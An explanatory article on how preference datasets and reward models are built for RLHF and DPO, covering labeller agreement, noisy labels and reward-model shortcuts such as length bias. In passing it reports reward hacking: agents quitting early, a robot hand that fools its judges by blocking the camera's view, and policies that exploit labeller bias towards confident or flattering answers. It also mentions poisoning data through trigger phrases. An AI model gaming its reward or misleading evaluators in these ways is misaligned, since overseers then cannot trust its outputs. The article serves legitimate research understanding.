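# Why reward models are hard to train, and how preference datasets take their place in fine-tuning

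## From human judgements to a fine-tuned model

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller body of chosen material, teaches it to do so. Some of this material consists of example answers to imitate. Much of the rest consists of judgements, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A preference dataset is a fixed collection of prompts, paired responses and labels showing which response in each pair was chosen and which was rejected.

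Developers have two main ways of using such judgements to improve a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements with a numerical score, then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and proposed a method, DPO, that drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods are part of what is now called post-training, a suite of techniques that grew up around RLHF (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

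### Why people compare responses

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error using a numerical reward, which the designer traditionally writes by hand. This works well for chess, where the rules define winning, but badly for goals that people recognise more easily than they can define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. There are many such cases in games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards.

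Formulas for scoring text have the same problem. Researchers long graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, although critics had found that its scores matched human judgement poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to maximise a learned reward instead, and people rated its summaries above those optimised for ROUGE.

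Another option is to write good answers and have the model copy them. Imitation teaches a model a lot, and RLHF usually starts with it. But the imitation objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, as Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, and it pushes the model towards the poor examples in the collection as well as the good ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a model trained on demonstrations also has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. And people cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

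People find it easier to compare two pieces of writing than to write or score one. Few readers could write a good short poem on demand, but most can say which of two they prefer, as Lambert illustrates in *Lecture 8* with two models' verses about an optimistic goldfish. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that people in early experiments had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks, even though a choice might seem to carry less information than a mark out of ten.

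A comparison gives only a relative judgement. Lambert points out in his online *RLHF Book* that the chosen response may still be wrong, just less wrong than its rival. Judging is also not always easy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count people's poor evaluation of difficult tasks among the method's fundamental limits in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

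### One prompt through three stages

If asked how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt, a pretrained model might reply with three more questions about laundry, because lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, corrects this by training the model to reproduce good responses to thousands of prompts, token by token.

The SFT model now answers, though not always in the same way, because it assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from that distribution. Asked twice, it might produce these two:

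- Response A: blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with detergent, and keep it out of the dryer until the mark has gone.
- Response B: wine stains are a common nuisance, and a hot wash should take care of it.

In the second stage, a labeller reads both responses and picks A, which makes one row of a preference dataset. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It trains on many thousands of these rows until it tends to score the chosen response above the rejected one.

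Turning scores into predicted choices takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words: each response has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt *x* with responses *A* and *B* and a score *r*,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

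If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the chance is about 73%. Scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. They also included a 10% chance that the labeller answered at random, because people make mistakes no matter how wide the gap in scores is.

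The third stage needs no labellers. The developers make two copies of the SFT model. They freeze one, called the reference model, and train the other, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is a whole response, so the policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates new responses to the wine question and thousands of other prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in early work, then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

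Labellers will never have seen some of those responses. Suppose the policy generates a response C that recommends white vinegar. The reward model can score C too, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on any number of new responses. This is also risky, because the score for C is a guess about what a labeller would have said.

### The objective, and what holds it back

A policy trained only to maximize the score could drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. This movement is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

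$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *π* is the policy, *π*<sub>ref</sub> the reference model and *y* a response. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the wine question, and the reference model gives each of them 50%. If training moves the policy to 80% for A and 20% for B, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183, about 0.19 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

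The full RLHF objective is the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompts from the collection *D*, and it pulls the policy towards A. The second pulls it back towards the reference model, with a strength that the developer sets through beta. With A's score at 1, B's at 0 and beta at 0.5, the two terms trade off like this:

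| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The best policy chooses response A about 88% of the time, because raising that share further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The optimum falls to 62% if beta is raised to 2, and passes 99.99% if beta is lowered to 0.1. The one-point gap in score meant only that about 73% of judgements would favour A, so with a small beta the policy turns a moderate preference into a near certainty.

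Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style.

### Where the direct route departs

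DPO starts from the same rows, with A chosen and B rejected for the wine question. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a response's reward can be computed from how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does, scaled by beta. Training then becomes a classification problem on the fixed pairs, and each step raises the probability of A relative to B. It needs no separate scorer and samples no new responses, so it never uses response C. Both methods still require someone to compare responses first.

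### From simulated robots to assistants

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. With 700 such choices per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. For seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 choices each and got mixed results. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect. The team trained the reward model and the policy together as new comparisons arrived. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, performance was poor. In Pong,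 some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to text with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations. About 5,000 of these judgements were enough to change the style of a passage, and people preferred the fine-tuned model's positive or vividly descriptive text to the original's at least 86% of the time. For summaries the team used 60,000 judgements, and the resulting models were "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked these summaries, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The timing of collection mattered again. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons to one whose reward model was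 trained on a fixed early batch 71% of the time. For style, the fixed batch worked just as well.

Stiennon and colleagues took up the summarising problem in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of labellers. They collected judgements in large batches, retraining between them, and published 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback, beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries written by the models trained on feedback, but controlling for length lowered their preference rates by only about five points.

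*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) marked the step from summaries to general assistants. It described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the three-stage recipe that later researchers treat as standard. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. The supervised stage used some 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the PPO stage 31,000. For each reward-model prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight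 differences in data collection.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. The first dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. The team skipped the usual supervised stage and started from a model trained to behave as though its prompt were full of good example dialogues. They used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

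They put more weight on fresh data. For about five weeks they retrained the reward model and policy roughly weekly and sent the new policies back to the crowdworkers, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included comparisons from these later, better models.

When DPO appeared in 2023, public preference datasets already existed, and Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse them rather than gather new judgements. Training recipes have since added stages but kept the preference pairs. The RLHF Book describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, as training on about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relies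 far more on checkable answers, but its last training stage still uses reward models for general preferences.

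## Getting usable preference judgements from people

The usefulness of preference labels depends on choices developers make before labelling starts: whom they hire, what they ask for, and how much of each opinion they record.

### Choosing and instructing the labellers

For their Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues recruited people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. New workers began with a paid training round, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and paid them by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing. Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT candidates on spotting sensitive content, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's researchers screened more lightly. They read conversations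 crowdworkers had written and kept the good writers, guessing that they would also be good judges.

Hiring labellers for their agreement with the researchers creates what Casper and colleagues call a clear selection effect. The labellers may also differ from the eventual users. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

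Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which labellers they had hired. A second group, who had not been screened and had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the second group of labellers came from the same vendors as the first, so these tests provide little evidence about the wider public's preferences.

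The instructions have to define what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and warned that there were no hard rules for trading one off against another. Labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

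InstructGPT's labellers had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. They put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what was helpful, though it told them that lying was not helpful.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues could find no public research on how the wording of instructions to labellers affects the labels. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that labs normally don't release these instructions, so outsiders would struggle to study the effect.

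### What to record

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the biggest decision about format is whether to collect ratings or rankings. A rating scores one response on its own, such as four out of five, while a ranking orders responses to the same prompt. Most developers train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary information.

Ratings carry more information than comparisons, but Casper and colleagues point out that they take more effort, vary more between people and shift with the order of the examples. Comparisons, however, do not show how much better the winner was. In Casper and colleagues' example, an evaluator always values type A responses at 1. The evaluator values type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. Type A wins most of the comparisons, even though type B's average score is 4.

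Graded comparisons recover some of this. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". For its early assistants, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Stiennon and colleagues asked for confidence on a nine-point scale. Most of this detail disappears before training, when developers reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. Anthropic used the grades only to discard comparisons where the worker expressed the weakest possible preference.

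Allowing ties spares labellers from inventing a preference, but it produces fewer usable comparisons. InstructGPT's instructions encouraged labellers to give similar responses the same rank, and the team dropped these ties before training the reward model. Ranking many responses at once yields many pairs from a single reading of the prompt, but those pairs are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

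In a conversation, labellers can compare only the last reply, which is the usual practice, or compare two replies at every turn and continue with the one they chose. Anthropic did the latter and got about four comparisons from a typical conversation. This method requires developers to keep a model running for the labellers to talk to, and each choice affects the rest of the conversation. In Anthropic's harmlessness sessions, workers picked the worse reply, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The researchers thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

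Companies also collect judgements from their users, by showing two answers side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This is cheap, but Casper and colleagues warn that the data can be biased or even deliberately poisoned.

### Buying the judgements

Many labs buy preference data from specialist vendors. Lambert, a practitioner, gives the example of a smaller contract costing about $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the task, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of these early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert says that larger contracts vary substantially.

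The schedule is tight because the responses should come from the model in training or a closely related one, and that model keeps changing. If a lab is still building its training pipeline when the labels arrive, they may be out of date before it can use them. Delivery is hard to postpone because vendors book their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

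As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods. Many newer teams avoid the expense of human labeling by using labels from AI judges.

### How often people agree

Two people guessing at random would agree on half of all pairs. The three projects measured these rates:

| Task | Who was compared | Agreement |
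|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, training data | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's conversations | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

The researchers who wrote the summary instructions agreed with each other no more often than the labellers agreed with them, so careless labelling cannot fully explain the disagreement. Agreement depended heavily on how hard the pair was to compare. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same fine-tuned model, and about 80% when one summary was human-written and the other came from a supervised model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of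 that increase may have come from persuasion, but some probably came from one reader pointing out what another had missed.

A simple calculation shows how much error a 73% agreement rate could imply. Assume that every pair has a right answer, and that two labellers each get it wrong with probability *e*, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

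This gives an *e* of about 0.16, so a reward model that always picked the right answer would match a single labeller's choice only 84% of the time. That ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that every pair is equally hard. If labellers instead always agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time overall, but the best achievable accuracy would be 73%.

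People may also disagree without anyone making an error. If 84% of people sincerely prefer one response and 16% the other, two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same if the minority were mistaken. Casper and colleagues object that standard methods treat all such differences as noise, which lets the majority win and can disadvantage under-represented groups. They consider it a fundamental limitation that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

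Collecting several judgements of each pair at least shows where people disagree, but few public datasets include them. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, some of them experts in the subject. HelpSteer2-Disagreement, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, has 11,824 pairs. The project's later HelpSteer3-Preference covers more varied tasks and languages, and Lambert counts it among the largest recent releases of human preferences.

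*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an annotator chooses the right label from three options (A is better, B is better, or a tie). The average was 65% in MultiPref and 62% in HelpSteer2-Disagreement. Guessing would score 33%, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates in the table. The HelpSteer2 estimate is also less certain because the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity, so one "annotator" may be several people.

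Their analysis also suggests that many pairs have no clear winner. When they gave every annotator an equal say, about 12% of pairs in each dataset came out as ties. When they accounted for reliability, the share rose to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2-Disagreement.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Wrong labels also make responses look closer in quality than they are. Suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time, but that mistakes flip 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

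$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} = 0.75$$

The gap inferred from the noisy labels is 54% of its true size. The gap shrinks more when the preference is clear-cut. A 99% preference would look like 79%, and its gap would shrink to 29% of the true value. The better response still ranks higher as long as mistakes flip fewer than half the labels. But if beta stays the same, the policy moves less towards A, much as if the developers had nearly doubled beta.

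Like the 84% ceiling, this calculation assumes that one label is right and the other is a mistake. If 32% of people really do prefer B, 0.75 is the correct gap.

### Labels that software finds suspicious

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, and 48% of those in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. In HelpSteer it flagged under 4%.

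A flagged label is worth checking again, but it isn't necessarily wrong, since the classifier may be mistaken or the two responses may be about equally good. The figure for HH-RLHF needs particular caution because Pan and colleagues probably checked each response separately. They work with reward models that learn from labels on single responses, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons Anthropic collected. A classifier that assesses one response at a time could flag a good response that lost to a better one, or a poor response that was chosen over a worse one, even though the labeller chose correctly. This kind of check suits HelpSteer much better, because each response there has its own rating.

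### Mistakes that labellers share

Asking more people to judge each comparison helps when their mistakes are independent, but makes the labels worse when most of them make the same mistake. If 70% of labellers wrongly prefer the more confident of two answers, a majority of three will prefer it 78% of the time.

Casper and colleagues separate the problems with human feedback that better practice within RLHF could address from those it could not. The first group includes careless mistakes, biased or unrepresentative labellers, and people who deliberately corrupt the data, for example by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. It also includes cases where labellers cannot see everything that matters. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because the people judging it saw only flat images and could not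 tell the difference from that angle.

Two of the fundamental problems are that people cannot judge difficult work and are easily misled. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. Perry and colleagues found in the same year that people overlooked security holes introduced by AI coding assistants. People may also approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, although they could have checked the links with a single click.

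Labellers also tend to favour longer answers, and reward models can learn this preference. Lambert adds that labellers like certain formatting and tend to judge a response by its opening words. He considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than the bias towards flattery. Training on labels with any of these biases rewards the model for exploiting them, because a response earns credit when labellers approve of it, whether or not it deserves their approval.

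### Which remedies researchers have tested

Stiennon and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, asking more people. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers all made independent mistakes at the same rate, the calculation above would give about 78%, so voting worked roughly as well as it could have. It also tripled the judgements needed for each pair, and the team usually preferred to label more pairs once each. The test could not detect errors that researchers and labellers shared.

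Discarding doubtful labels has not reliably helped. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but was less accurate without them. Removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. When Huang and colleagues removed the least confident labels from MultiPref before DPO training, two of three benchmark scores rose slightly and the third fell.

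Huang and colleagues' own method, RGPO, weights annotators by their estimated reliability. It estimates the most likely right answer for each pair, then how often each annotator gives that answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It drops the pairs that come out as ties and, during training, gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. In one version of the formula, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable annotators are unanimous and 0.51 if they split three to two.

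The team tested RGPO with two base models and three direct training methods, using benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, but ten of those came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and had done very badly on HelpSteer2-Disagreement. The gains with DPO were smaller. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, for instance, training on MultiPref with RGPO raised one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% and lowered the other's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the benefit came from re-estimating the labels. Weighting the pairs without re-estimating their labels left DPO's scores about the same or slightly lower.

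Pan and colleagues proposed SelectiveRM, a method for training reward models that ignores a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that differ most from the model's scores for similar responses. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, the method reduced the mean squared error on the untouched test labels from 0.083 to 0.063. They chose datasets in which Cleanlab had flagged few labels, so that they could treat the original labels as correct. The results show that the method can recover from artificial mistakes, but they do not show how well it would handle the human mistakes in HH-RLHF.

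Both methods treat consistency as a sign of quality, so they are poorly suited to errors that most labellers share. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the noise is systematic, as it would be if labellers regularly approved of confident answers. RGPO could also treat an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes as unreliable.

Labs might need to change how they collect the data to address flattery. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Someone else might be less swayed by an answer that agrees with the writer. But a live conversation would then need a second person at every turn, which Lambert considers impractical.

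## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

A preference label records only which of two responses a labeller preferred. Training has to turn thousands of these labels into a function that scores any response, including those no labeller has seen.

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model. A small new layer, which turns the network's internal state (a long list of numbers) into a score, replaces the layer that turned that state into next-token probabilities. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the network processes the prompt and response together and produces the score at the last token, after it has processed all the text.

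At each training step, the network scores both responses in a pair. A loss then measures how badly the scores fit the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen response, *y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. Applying σ to the difference between the two scores gives the Bradley–Terry probability of the labeller's choice, so lowering the loss makes the recorded choices more probable.

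Suppose the network gives the cold-water answer to the wine question a score of 1.2 and the hot-wash answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks cold water is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.8</sup>), or 0.69. If the labeller picked it, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the label is reversed, the recorded choice had a predicted probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17.

Training then adjusts the weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The strength of this push equals the probability the network gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.31 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.69 when it does not. A label that disagrees with the scores therefore pushes more than twice as hard, whether the error is in the scores or the label. The push never reaches zero, so a network that ranks every training pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by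 widening the score gaps.

### Scores have no zero point

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it at 0.37. The constant can differ between prompts, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. Suppose the cold-water answer scores 1.2 and an answer to a question about tax scores 3. The tax answer is not necessarily better, since a reward model that subtracted 5 from every answer to that question would fit the labels just as well. More data of this kind would not show which answer is better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt under the Bradley–Terry model.

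This does little harm in reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes the expected reward by the same amount for every policy. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. But the constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every training example below a fixed score. Such comparisons require a further assumption, such as that people rated single responses on the same scale for every prompt.

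The size of the gap between two scores matters. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving beta. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

### Overfitting and wrong labels

Casper and colleagues list five problems with reward models and think better practice could solve only one of them, the cost and difficulty of evaluation. They call the other four fundamental: one person's values are hard to express as a function, a single function cannot represent a diverse society, a reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct labels, and training a model to maximise an imperfect score leads it to exploit the score's errors. Overfitting is a more ordinary problem, and developers have better tools against it.

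InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when it was trained on shuffled pairs. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network processed the same text up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The team stopped the overfitting by averaging the losses of all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step, which required processing each response only once. They reported much better accuracy on held-out comparisons but gave no figure. Lambert adds that the averaging keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the training, and that most developers now train reward models for only one pass.

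InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model avoided the instability of larger ones and was a better starting point for the value function, the network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. Pan and colleagues freeze the language model and train only a small network on its internal representations. With ordinary training, the squared error on a safety dataset fell from 0.087 with a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.078 with a 72-billion-parameter one.

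More data fixes overfitting as long as it includes new prompts, not just more pairs from the old ones. It also helps with independent labelling mistakes, because correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones. But the gaps between scores would still be too small.

Noise-robust losses are meant to get some of this benefit without new labels, by correcting for an expected error rate or ignoring suspicious examples. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the same safety dataset and compared 15 existing methods with their own, SelectiveRM. Ordinary training had an error of 0.089, and every method improved on it. A simple correction from 2017 reached 0.083, the best existing method 0.062 and SelectiveRM 0.057. The benefit was smaller when they trained policies on the reward models' scores. With one 7-billion-parameter model, SelectiveRM raised the safety score on jailbreak prompts from 0.658 to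 0.684. These reward models were trained on labels for single responses, so the results may not carry over exactly to the pairwise loss. SelectiveRM also works best when the developer knows roughly what share of the labels is wrong.

### Length and other shortcuts

A reward model can also fit correct labels for the wrong reasons. Longer answers often contain more information, so labellers choose them slightly more often, and length is far easier to detect than accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) trained reward models on human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogue pairs (RLCD). Always picking the longer response would have matched the labels only 56%, 60% and 63% of the time, respectively. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

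The team followed individual training pairs to see how a small imbalance had grown so large. The reward models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. When they scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. The team also trained policies with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred these policies' answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for policies trained with the learned reward. Results were similarly close on the other two datasets, although the judges may also have favoured longer answers.

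Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the training data. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy and then the correlation between length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

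Balancing meant discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. It removed the correlation with length on two datasets but lowered accuracy by seven to nine points on all three, and on WebGPT the reward model did little better than guessing. Some loss was likely, since a shortcut that works on the training pairs usually works on similar test pairs too. Adding mismatched pairs worked better, reducing the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy. In each of these pairs, a response that had lost its original comparison was labeled as better than a response to a different prompt, which trained the model to score relevant responses higher.

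Developers of later reward models, such as the open Skywork-Reward-V2 family (2025), curated their data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, along with one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from 2023. They used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. The 2023 model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports standard reward models that give lower scores to longer maths answers.

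Curation seems to have weakened the old bias toward longer responses, and in some cases reversed it. Across the varied tasks in RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the 2023 model and 0.27 for the best-known Skywork model. The two models differ in size and design as well as data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from curation.

Length is only one of the possible shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *UNMASK* (2026) found such cues in RewardBench 2, where nine of the ten features that best identified rejected responses in one category had nothing to do with their wording. Fein and colleagues found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average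 of 22.6%. They also tested flattery, using only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time.

Features like these help predict labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten models on HH-RLHF, and none scored above 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model rose to 0.84 when they added the response's length, signs of a refusal, a toxicity score and similarity to the prompt as inputs. The higher score means the model better predicts what labellers chose, but it doesn't necessarily judge quality better, since length may have swayed the labellers.

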